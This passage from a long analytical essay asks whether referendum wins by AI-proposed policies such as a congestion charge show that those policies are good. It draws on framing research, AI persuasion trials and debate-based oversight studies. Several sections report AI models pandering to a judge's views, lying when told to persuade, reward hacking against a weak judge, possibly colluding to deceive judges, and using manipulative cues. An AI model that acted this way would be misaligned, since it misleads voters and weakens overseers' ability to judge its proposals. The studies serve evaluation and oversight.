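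Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the tactics. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. An AI might therefore win a low-turnout referendum by mobilising people who already support the charge, without convincing anyone that it is good.

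The correlations don't prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. All eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. Signing a petition online is also easier than voting, and people who have just spent several minutes discussing it with an AI may find it awkward to refuse.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects in real campaigns

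The people in these trials had agreed to take part, and researchers usually paid them. A referee of Lin and colleagues' study noted that someone willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. The referee also doubted that a shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale would mean much in a national election full of competing messages. Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

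Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect in the presidential race was small because Americans already knew so much about Donald Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. If they are right, voters are easier to persuade about an unfamiliar policy than about a famous candidate. Voters might be as easy to persuade about a new congestion charge as they were about the psychedelics measure, then become harder to persuade after a year of argument, as in a presidential race. That would favour holding the vote late, once residents have heard most of the facts from several sources.

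Conversation may add less persuasive power than Hackenburg and colleagues' trials suggest. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that tailoring adds little, but in their much larger trials a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Even if Argyle and colleagues are right about conversation, that is only partly reassuring, because the 200-word message alone moved opinion by 6.9 points and a city can post one to every household.

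Distrust may offer some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a trial in which ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus views and was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Residents who know that a chatbot speaks for the charge's sponsor might likewise discount what it tells them, whether or not it is right.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle argues that democracy depends on persuasion, and that ideally people change their minds in response to evidence. This works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions. Most people in these trials heard one side from an AI that nobody contradicted, so the effect might be much smaller in a referendum with a well-funded opposition.

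## Framing effects and the record of real votes

A proposer can change how people vote on a policy by describing it differently. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same two options, described by the number of people who would die.

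| Description | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 28% |
| "400 people will die" | 22% | 78% |

In a referendum, the certain programme would win easily under the first description and lose badly under the second. Unless the two programmes are equally good, one of these majorities chose the worse programme. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the preference reverses because people avoid risks when an option looks like a gain and take them when it looks like a loss.

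### How large framing effects are

The original gap of 50 percentage points was unusually large. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by the psychologist Richard Klein, repeated the experiment in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants and found an effect about half as big. With an effect that size, if opinion were evenly balanced overall, roughly 63% would choose the certain programme under one description and 37% under the other.

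Some of the effect may come from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean *at least* 200. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the options said "exactly", although other researchers dispute his explanation. If he is right, a fuller description would protect voters from this kind of framing.

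In real policy debates, a frame usually draws attention to one consideration among several, rather than presenting the same numbers in a different way. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, but when it mentioned the risk of violence, only 45% did.

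Average effects are smaller. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's 2022 meta-analysis of 138 political framing experiments found medium-sized effects on attitudes and negligible effects on behaviour. Voting in a referendum falls somewhere between expressing an attitude and acting on it, because getting to the polling station takes effort but marking the ballot is much like answering a survey question.

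### When voters hear both sides

Sniderman and Theriault also gave some people both frames at once, and those people were more likely to choose the position that fitted their existing values.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames more thoroughly in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In one experiment, people read about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some frames stressed the open space it would preserve, and others stressed the economic cost. A separate group had already rated how effective each frame was. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled out, leaving opinion close to that of people who had seen no frame. A strong frame outweighed a weak one even when people saw the weak one twice.

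A strong frame in this experiment is one that people find effective, whether or not it is accurate. Hearing both sides might not help much if the best argument against a congestion charge is a dull table of delivery costs and the best argument for it is a photograph of a child with an inhaler. Timing matters too. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman spread competing frames over several weeks, and many people followed whichever one they had seen last.

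### The words on the ballot

The ballot question is usually the last frame a voter sees. In 2016 Pennsylvanians voted twice on raising the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The April question mentioned the existing limit of 70, and about 51% voted no. That vote didn't count because legislators had withdrawn the question, though too late to take it off the ballot. The November question asked only whether judges should have to retire at 75, and about 51% voted yes. Anyone who didn't know about the existing limit could have taken the November question for a new restriction on judges.

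The wording may not explain the whole reversal, because the April vote was in a primary and the November vote was in a presidential election, with different voters. Pollsters can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people different wordings. Any difference in the answers then comes from the wording, not from who answered, according to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll.

An accident in California came closer to doing this in a real election. In 2010, courts ordered changes to the wording of two ballot measures, one on state and local tax revenue and one that would have overturned the state's global-warming law. Fresno County failed to make the changes, so its residents voted on different wording from the rest of the state. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses the mistake to study how much wording affects votes and whether a prominent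 campaign limits the effect. The study has the advantage of using real ballots, but its comparison has to allow for political differences between Fresno and the rest of California.

The effect of rewording varies between ballot measures. In *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects*, Rossier (2021) randomly gave online participants one of two versions of two ballot questions. The rewording drastically reduced support for one measure but had inconclusive results for the other.

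Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan (2015) tested whether ordinary campaign information would remove the effect of ballot wording. In their survey experiment, wording could change the outcome even on contentious questions of individual rights, but the effect shrank greatly when participants also learned which well-known interest groups had endorsed each side.

That is encouraging for measures with familiar supporters and opponents, but less so for a minor ordinance that no group has examined, or one where every group relied on the AI proposer's own summary. Even when endorsements remove the framing effect, they don't necessarily make the vote more accurate. If voters follow the chamber of commerce instead of the ballot title, the result is about as informative as the chamber's judgment.

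### Searching for the best wording

Most framing experiments compare two or three versions. An AI system could write hundreds, all accurate, and test them before the campaign begins. Suppose the vote share for the same congestion charge varies with its wording, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The table shows how many points the proposer should expect to gain by picking the wording that tests best instead of a typical one. The last two columns allow for chance errors in the tests.

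| Wordings tried | If tests were perfect | If 1,000 people judge each wording | If 100 people judge each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Testing each wording on more people helps more than writing more wordings. With 100 people per wording, the top scorer often wins by chance, and testing 1,000 wordings this way gains no more than testing ten on 1,000 people each. Testing 100 wordings on 1,000 people each would take 100,000 participants, which few cities could afford. Simulated voters would be far cheaper, but the search would also favour wordings that score well because of the simulation's mistakes.

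A gain of 3.9 points could make a win much less informative. Suppose that under a typical wording, good charges average 53% of the vote and bad ones 47%, each with a standard deviation of five points. Good charges then win 73% of the time and bad ones 27%, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. With 3.9 extra points for both, good charges win 92% of the time and bad ones 57%, and the ratio falls to 1.6. After a win, an observer who started at even odds should be 62% confident that the charge is good, instead of 73%.

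Opponents can search for wordings of their own, and the proposer doesn't always control the ballot question. But having an official write it doesn't guarantee neutral wording. In 2008 California's attorney general changed the title of Proposition 8 from "Limit on Marriage" to "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". Both titles were accurate. The measure's supporters challenged the new one in court and lost, but voters passed the measure anyway, with 52% of the vote.

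### What voters reward at elections

Framing experiments show that votes can change while a policy stays the same, but they can't show how often voters end up with good policies. To study that, researchers need a real policy with a measurable benefit, and disaster spending is one of the better examples.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes for the president's party in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, after removing national swings.

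Each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after discounting future benefits. Voters showed no sign of rewarding this spending, but they did reward relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points. Nationally, the party gained about one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Governments spent accordingly, with about $3 billion a year going to relief and $195 million to preparedness.

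An AI system that learned from these elections would propose relief cheques and neglect the levees. The cheques need not be bad policy, and Healy and Malhotra think voters show competence when they reward help after a disaster. But the votes gave politicians no reason to invest in levees, which would have saved far more.

The study doesn't establish that voters dislike prevention. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending also went to shared projects, so voters may have been responding to who got the money. They were also choosing a president, with disaster spending as one small consideration, and most probably didn't know how much had been spent on their county's flood defences.

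In national surveys by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, large majorities supported spending more on prevention even when it meant higher taxes or less relief, and still did after hearing arguments for relief. The researchers suggest that voters don't reward prevention because they seldom hear about it. Healy and Malhotra's own example from California supports their view. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Los Angeles County voted for it by two to one, although most of the money was for levees elsewhere.

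Gilens and colleagues also found that prevention measures put to American voters by ballot passed as often as other measures. This is good evidence that voters don't reject prevention, but it casts some doubt on whether they recognise good value. If prevention measures really are much better value than the average measure, voters who could tell the difference ought to pass them more often. Because the pass rates are equal, a win is little evidence of which kind of measure it was. The comparison is only suggestive and doesn't measure a likelihood ratio, because individual measures may vary in quality and the $15 estimate comes from federal programmes.

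### Sharks, droughts and football

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels criticize voters more strongly. They argue that people punish governments for bad times whether or not the government had anything to do with them, a pattern they call blind retrospection. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. President Woodrow Wilson's vote that November was about three percentage points lower in the state's beach counties than they would have expected without the attacks. They also found that incumbents did worse where the weather had been too wet or too dry.

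If they are right, the fact that voters kept a policy is weaker evidence that the policy is good than it seems. For example, voters asked to renew a congestion charge might reject it because the summer's weather was bad.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) compared records of every fatal shark attack in American history with county results from presidential elections between 1872 and 2012, and found little evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank under other reasonable analyses. When they ran the same analysis on states and years without shark attacks, they often found apparent effects just as large. Achen and Bartels replied that their critics' statistical work didn't take account of the politics of the time, and they stand by the finding.

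A similar dispute arose over college football. Healy, Malhotra and Cecilia Mo found in 2010 that incumbents did better when the local team won shortly before the election. Fowler and Pablo Montagnes looked for patterns that should appear if football affected votes, didn't find them, and concluded in 2015 that the original result was probably a coincidence.

Other critics accept that disasters affect votes but deny that this makes voters irrational. Voters can learn from a flood whether the government maintained the drains and how well it organises a rescue. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents for severe weather but punished them much more for refusing a governor's request for aid, so voters were at least partly judging performance.

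The shark attacks were a good test in principle because no president could have prevented them, so any effect on the vote would have been an error. But there was only one such summer, so a coincidence could explain the result. The weather studies cover many more cases, but it is harder to say what a sensible voter should have done in each. Neither kind of study directly measures how often voters choose the better of two policies.

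### Policies made with and without referendums

Another approach is to compare places that let citizens vote on policy with places that leave it to representatives. About half of American states allow citizens to put laws on the ballot. John Matsusaka found that from 1960 to 1990, state and local governments in those states together spent about 4% less per person than those in other states. In the early twentieth century, however, they had spent more. People will see the lower spending as evidence for or against direct democracy depending on whether they think government is too large or too small.

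Lars Feld and Marcel Savioz (1997) looked at economic output per worker, a measure with broader appeal, and found that it was about 5% higher in Swiss cantons (the equivalent of states) where citizens had more power over the budget. The votes may not have caused this, because cantons with frugal, well-organised citizens might have both adopted stronger referendum rights and done better economically. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann (2011) dealt with part of this problem by following cantons from 1890 to 2000 and using national referendums to estimate what their voters wanted. They still found that compulsory budget referendums reduced spending by about 12%, less than earlier studies had suggested.

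A court ruling provided a cleaner comparison. Many Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, until the Federal Court forced them to hand the decision to elected councils. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner (2019) followed about 1,400 municipalities and found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% after the change, and by more for more marginalised groups. The immigrants hadn't become better qualified, so the referendums had probably rejected many applicants whom a council would have accepted on the same facts. Unlike voters, councils had to give reasons that a court could review. These were votes on people, though, and prejudice against an applicant may distort a vote more than feelings about a road charge would.

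The strongest design is a randomised trial, and Benjamin Olken (2010) ran one in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages chose local development projects, such as roads and wells, at meetings of village representatives, and the others chose them by direct vote. Voting made villagers much more satisfied with the projects and more likely to think they would benefit, but had much less effect on which projects the villages chose. So voting can itself increase approval of a policy. A city that surveys residents after a referendum might find them happier with the charge partly because they got to vote on it.

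### AI-drafted laws that won votes

The most direct evidence would come from laws that AI systems drafted and people then voted on. Few cases are well documented, and nearly all come from councils and legislatures, where a small number of politicians vote. Porto Alegre's 2023 ordinance on stolen water meters is still the best known. Councilman Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 289-character prompt and received an eight-article bill, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The first draft was incomplete, and Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting staff told him.

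One of the ideas was ChatGPT's own. If the water company took more than 30 days to replace a stolen meter, the owner wouldn't have to pay the water bill. Rosário thought it was a good idea and kept it.

Rosário deliberately chose a boring subject on which a bill would pass easily, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*. If almost any bill on the subject would have passed, good or bad, the unanimous vote has a likelihood ratio close to 1. After the mayor signed the bill, Rosário revealed that an AI had written it. One councillor called for its repeal, and the council's president called it a dangerous precedent. The text hadn't changed, so at least some of the approval seems to have depended on who people thought had written it. A councillor might reasonably say that AI authorship is a reason to check a bill more carefully, but that also implies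 that the unanimous vote involved little checking. Nobody appears to have published figures on how the ordinance has worked, such as how quickly the company now replaces meters.

In 2024, Arizona state representative Alexander Kolodin used ChatGPT to help draft part of a law on political deepfakes. According to KJZZ (2024), a public radio station in Phoenix, he may have been the first lawmaker to pass a law regulating AI with AI's help. ChatGPT also helped write a similar bill in Massachusetts, which hadn't become law by then. Too many other things affect whether a bill passes for us to infer anything about drafting quality from these two outcomes.

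More recent cases are harder to assess because AI use has become routine. Legislators in South Dakota used chatbots during the 2026 session to draft or refine bills and to prepare talking points about them (News From The States, 2026). In Vermont, state representative Monique Priestley uses AI to research bills and to write short explanations for colleagues whose support she wants (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). The same tools therefore help produce both the policy and the argument for it. Priestley says she always has another person look over her proposals.

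By far the most detailed record comes from Kingsland, Georgia, where the city manager, Lee Spell, gave a reporter nearly three years of his ChatGPT history. The council's 3–0 vote for the data centre ordinance was one of many such approvals. An anti-discrimination policy took a single prompt to draft and passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance. Some drafting sessions lasted three minutes or less, and nobody told the council before it voted that ChatGPT had written the text.

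The faulty water fee was in a separate ordinance on preventing dirty water from flowing back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to add a fee resolution and a staff guide, Spell replied "yes" each time, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that the water superintendent said the $25 annual fee should have been a one-time charge.

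The data centre ordinance had its first real test eleven days after it passed, when a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. In an April meeting, a local environmental group's representative then told Spell about the missing public hearing, which nobody on the council had raised before voting. The commander of a nearby naval base also urged the city to hold off. The businessman withdrew his request in May. By then, News4JAX reported, the city had proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days.

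These two ordinances show that faulty AI-drafted laws can win votes, as can faulty laws that people draft. They can't show how often this happens. The reporter examined the ordinances because ChatGPT had written them, and errors are more newsworthy than a policy that works. Kingsland's other AI-drafted measures may be sound.

Even a much longer list of AI-drafted laws wouldn't show whether winning predicts quality, because a likelihood ratio also depends on the proposals that lost. Losing proposals rarely make the news, and politicians have little reason to announce that a chatbot wrote their failed bill. It is also unclear which laws belong on the list. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, has proposed a constitutional amendment that would invalidate laws in which AI had replaced human decision-making. But she hasn't explained how anyone would determine whether it had, according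 to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026).

The record of real votes cannot yet show whether AI-proposed policies that win are more likely to be good. A useful study would have to register AI-drafted proposals before the votes, follow those that lose as well as those that win, and judge them all by the same standard. If good proposals passed 90% of the time and bad ones 60%, researchers would need roughly 30 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Collecting 30 bad proposals might take some time, since officials may be reluctant to admit that a proposal was bad.

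## Tests that change the case made for a proposal

In a real referendum each proposal gets one campaign, so nobody can see how it would have done with another. Evaluators can find out by writing different pitches for the same proposal and showing each one to different voters.

### Good and bad proposals, plain and optimised pitches

The basic experiment uses proposals that evaluators already know to be good or bad, in equal numbers. Someone writes a plain description of each proposal, and the AI system writes the most persuasive pitch it can. Each voter reads one randomly chosen version and votes. Statisticians call this a crossed design because both good and bad proposals appear in both versions.

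Suppose good proposals win 70% of votes and bad ones 30% when they are described plainly, as in the example at the start. Suppose also that optimised pitches raise those rates to 90% and 75%.

| Pitch | Good proposals win | Bad proposals win | Gap, in points | Likelihood ratio of a win | Chance the proposal is good after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 40 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Optimised | 90% | 75% | 15 | 1.2 | 55% |

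The share of proposals that win rises from 50% to about 83%, but a win is now much weaker evidence that a proposal is good. Anyone who judged the system by its win rate would think it had improved.

Evaluators should report both the lift, which is how much the optimised pitch adds to the win rate, and the gap between the win rates of good and bad proposals. Here the lift is 20 points for good proposals and 45 for bad ones, so the gap shrinks by 25 points. An average lift of 32.5 points would hide this. The gap can also mislead if evaluators publish it without the win rates. In the earlier example of a campaigner who adds 20 points to good and bad proposals alike, the gap stays at 40 points while the likelihood ratio falls to 1.8.

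The experiment needs many proposals as well as many voters, because ten thousand votes on one charge would show only how persuasive one leaflet is. Evaluators would need roughly 90 good and 90 bad proposals for each kind of pitch to have a good chance of detecting a 25-point change in the gap from wins and losses alone. They could use fewer proposals if they compared vote shares, which also show how close each result was.

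In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with detective stories instead of policies. In each of four stories, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment, such as a preference for long answers or technical language. They restyled the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, earning a bonus if they were right.

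Restyling moved verdicts towards the restyled side by 8.6 percentage points (plausibly anywhere from 3 to 14). A shift that size would give a congestion charge with 42% support a narrow majority. The facts of each story stayed the same, though the wordier style added a supporting reason. The researchers kept only restyled debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so restyling would probably have a smaller effect in a typical debate. Their main analysis also assumes that restyling helps true and false accusations equally, so it can measure how far restyling moves verdicts but not whether it changes the gap between true and false accusations.

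### Arguing for the proposal it ranks lower

Evaluators can also have the system argue for a policy it rates lower. Suppose it rates a charge with a night discount above one without. Evaluators ask it for the strongest case for each and show the two pitches to similar voters. If both charges do equally well, the system's success with voters is no evidence of which charge it rates higher. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, applies the same reasoning to factual claims. If models can persuade people either for or against a claim, their persuasiveness can't depend on whether the claim is true.

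Evaluators can use this test on new policies because nobody has to know which charge is better. But it shows only whether votes follow the system's ranking, which may be wrong.

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether people were persuaded of something true. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had advisers argue for assigned answers to puzzles about physics, probability and logic. One puzzle asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. The researchers told the AI advisers to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. The table shows how often people gave up their own answer for the adviser's.

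| Adviser | People's confidence beforehand | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong | Likelihood ratio of being persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Low | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | High | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Another participant | High | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

Changing someone's mind was modest evidence that a human adviser was right, but hardly any evidence that GPT-5 was. The samples were small enough that chance could explain both this difference and GPT-4.5's slightly better results when it was wrong.

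Human advisers succeeded 26% of the time when defending false answers they had rejected themselves, compared with 43% for false answers they had originally chosen. Voters may therefore have some clue that a human advocate is insincere. GPT-4.5 gave a clue too, by abandoning its assigned answer in some of the conversations where that answer was false but in almost none where it was true. GPT-5 never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the puzzles on which GPT-4.5 gave in most often. As models get better at following instructions, voters may lose this clue.

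Most policy questions have no agreed correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debates on 145 questions of this kind, all moral dilemmas or matters of opinion. Four models were first asked each question repeatedly to find the view each model gave consistently. They then argued both sides before another model acting as judge, and won more often when they defended the view they had given. But when a different model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A city that asked experts to grade the system's leaflets might therefore reach a different conclusion from one that counted votes. No people judged these debates, so it isn't known whether human voters would also be more persuaded when a model defends its own view.

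In the same experiment, the researchers described the judge's outlook to the models, then let them choose which side to argue. The researchers had made that outlook hostile to the model's own view, and the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. An AI proposer might likewise propose the charge it expects voters to like, even when it ranks another higher.

### Having someone else write the pitch

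To measure how much of a proposal's support depends on the AI system's presentation, an independent office can write a neutral description for randomly chosen voters to read instead of the AI's leaflet. If the proposal gets 58% among voters who read the leaflet and 51% among those who read the office's version, the AI's presentation added seven percentage points. Repeating the test with proposals of known quality would show whether bad proposals lose more support than good ones when described neutrally.

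If the office works only from the AI's leaflet, it will remove the slogans but repeat the same selection of facts. In the large British persuasion trials, factual claims were the models' most effective tool, so changing the tone might leave most of the effect. The office should therefore see the traffic model and every forecast the system produced, including those left out of the leaflet. It could then write two versions, one from the proposer's facts and one from the full record. Any difference in support between the two would come from the choice of facts.

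Even a neutral writer has to put one side's arguments first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference more than twice the effect of restyling. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story, so two of the cases may have been easier to solve. A city could avoid favoring one side by randomizing the order of the arguments across copies of the leaflet.

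### Letting an equally capable opponent reply

A proposal might have strong support only because nobody competent has argued against it. Evaluators can test this by asking a second AI system, as capable as the one that wrote the proposal, to argue for a no vote.

Researchers have studied similar contests as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge picks one. In a *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A resident who hears about a charge only from the system that designed it is the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept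 one model's answer is in much the same position. It adds that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both formats with science-fiction stories that the models had read but the judges couldn't see. Software checked whether each passage the models quoted was in the story. People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

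The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. With two debaters, this made AI judges more accurate, because arguments for right answers improved more than arguments for wrong ones. Judges became less accurate when a lone consultant argued without an opponent, because arguments for wrong answers then improved more.

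*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and questions about images, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters still made judges modestly more accurate, mainly when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made no clear difference to accuracy.

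One version of that experiment let the model choose which answer to defend, as an AI proposer chooses its policy. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge about as often for wrong answers as for right ones, so its success had a likelihood ratio of about 1. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

### When no hidden passage settles the question

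Khan and colleagues' set-up favoured the correct answer in ways that a campaign rarely does. A passage in the story settled each question, both debaters could find it, and the judge could trust the quotation. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right. No document settles whether a congestion charge will hurt shops in five years, and a forecast can't settle whether the charge is fair. An opponent also can't quote the proposer's unpublished forecasts without access to them. Each question about a story had exactly one right answer, whereas a charge can be better than the status quo by one standard and worse by another.

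Later experiments did not use hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single advocate reduced it by 1.3%. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose little-known developments in science and technology and recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people given a debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those given a single advocate. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and the two groups finished only nine points apart.

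Dividing the accuracy after a debate by the error rate gives the likelihood ratio of one person's verdict for either side.

| What people judged | Accuracy after a debate | Likelihood ratio of one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story | 88% | 7.3 |
| Disputed claims about COVID-19 | 70% | 2.3 |
| Little-known developments in science and technology | 58% | 1.4 |

The hidden text doesn't explain all of this decline, because the experiments also used different models, questions and people. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept only the better ones. But the experiment in the last row is probably closest to the situation of a resident reading about an unfamiliar charge. Accuracy rose somewhat, to 65%, when the 2026 researchers pooled the verdicts of small groups and gave confident people more weight. Having people discuss the debate before deciding didn't help.

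AI judges were unreliable stand-ins for people in the same 2026 study. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. A city that tested rival pitches on simulated voters could therefore misjudge whether hearing from an opponent would help its residents evaluate a proposal.

An opponent can also be too successful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. When the model trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. When a critic trained alongside it, the judge remained good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 75% instead of 73%. But in early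 trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers prevented this by limiting objections to 150 words, though this meant losing some useful detail.

Evaluators therefore have to check how the opponent's reply affects good proposals too. Suppose a reply cuts the win rate of optimised good proposals from 90% to 60% and that of bad ones from 75% to 20%. The likelihood ratio for a win then rises from 1.2 to 3. If the reply is so effective that only 5% of either kind win, the ratio falls to 1.

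The opponent should be about as capable as the proposer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' answers are harder to criticise, but that larger models are also better critics. Two copies of one model would be equally capable but might overlook the same flaw in a charge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. A model from a different developer would be a safer choice, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

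### Auditing how a pitch changes minds

Two pitches can each raise support for a proposal by ten points, one by explaining the new bus timetable and the other by frightening parents. The experiments above would score them the same. To tell them apart, evaluators have to examine what the system told people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to an AI that was instructed to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. Others talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments.

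The researchers used another AI model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the AI instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the other AI.

On policy questions, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, and more people agreed to sign a petition afterwards. But the manipulative version was no more effective than the other, though it used the cues more than three times as often. On investments, however, the manipulative version more often strengthened views that people already leaned towards, but it was no better at reversing them. On health, it reversed more people's views than the other version or the cards did.

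Counting cues measures how often a system attempts to bypass people's reasoning, whereas measuring belief change shows how often people are persuaded, by any means. A leaflet could contain many cues meant to frighten residents and have no effect, while one that reports only the streets where traffic fell might contain none of the eight cues and still win thousands of votes. In the conversations Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with *less* belief change, and disparaging other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

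Neither count shows whether a win is evidence that a policy is good. Evaluators could get closer to an answer by auditing the pitches used in the crossed experiment. If bad proposals gain more from optimised pitches and those pitches contain more cues, evaluators could penalise the cues and see whether the gap between good and bad proposals recovers. If bad proposals gain just as much without any cues, a rule against manipulative language won't help.

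Selecting truths to mislead people is also the hardest tactic to audit. When Jones and colleagues classified what their advisers had said, two researchers agreed reasonably well about most tactics, but much less about which true statements were misleading. Auditors would therefore have the most trouble spotting a system that misled people without telling outright falsehoods.

Results from one place may not apply to another. People in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a city would do best to run the audit on its own residents.

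### Who decides which test proposals are good

The crossed experiment works only if evaluators know which test proposals are better. They could use old policies whose effects researchers have measured, but the AI system and some voters may recognise them. Evaluators could also plant a fault in a sound proposal, such as a fee that costs more to collect than it raises. They would then know which version is worse, though voters may find planted faults easier or harder to notice than real ones.

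Random mistakes in the grading make votes look less informative than they are. Suppose evaluators misclassify one in five good proposals and one in five bad ones. With plain pitches, the proposals they call good would win 62% of the time and those they call bad 38%. They would report a likelihood ratio of 1.6 instead of the true 2.3.

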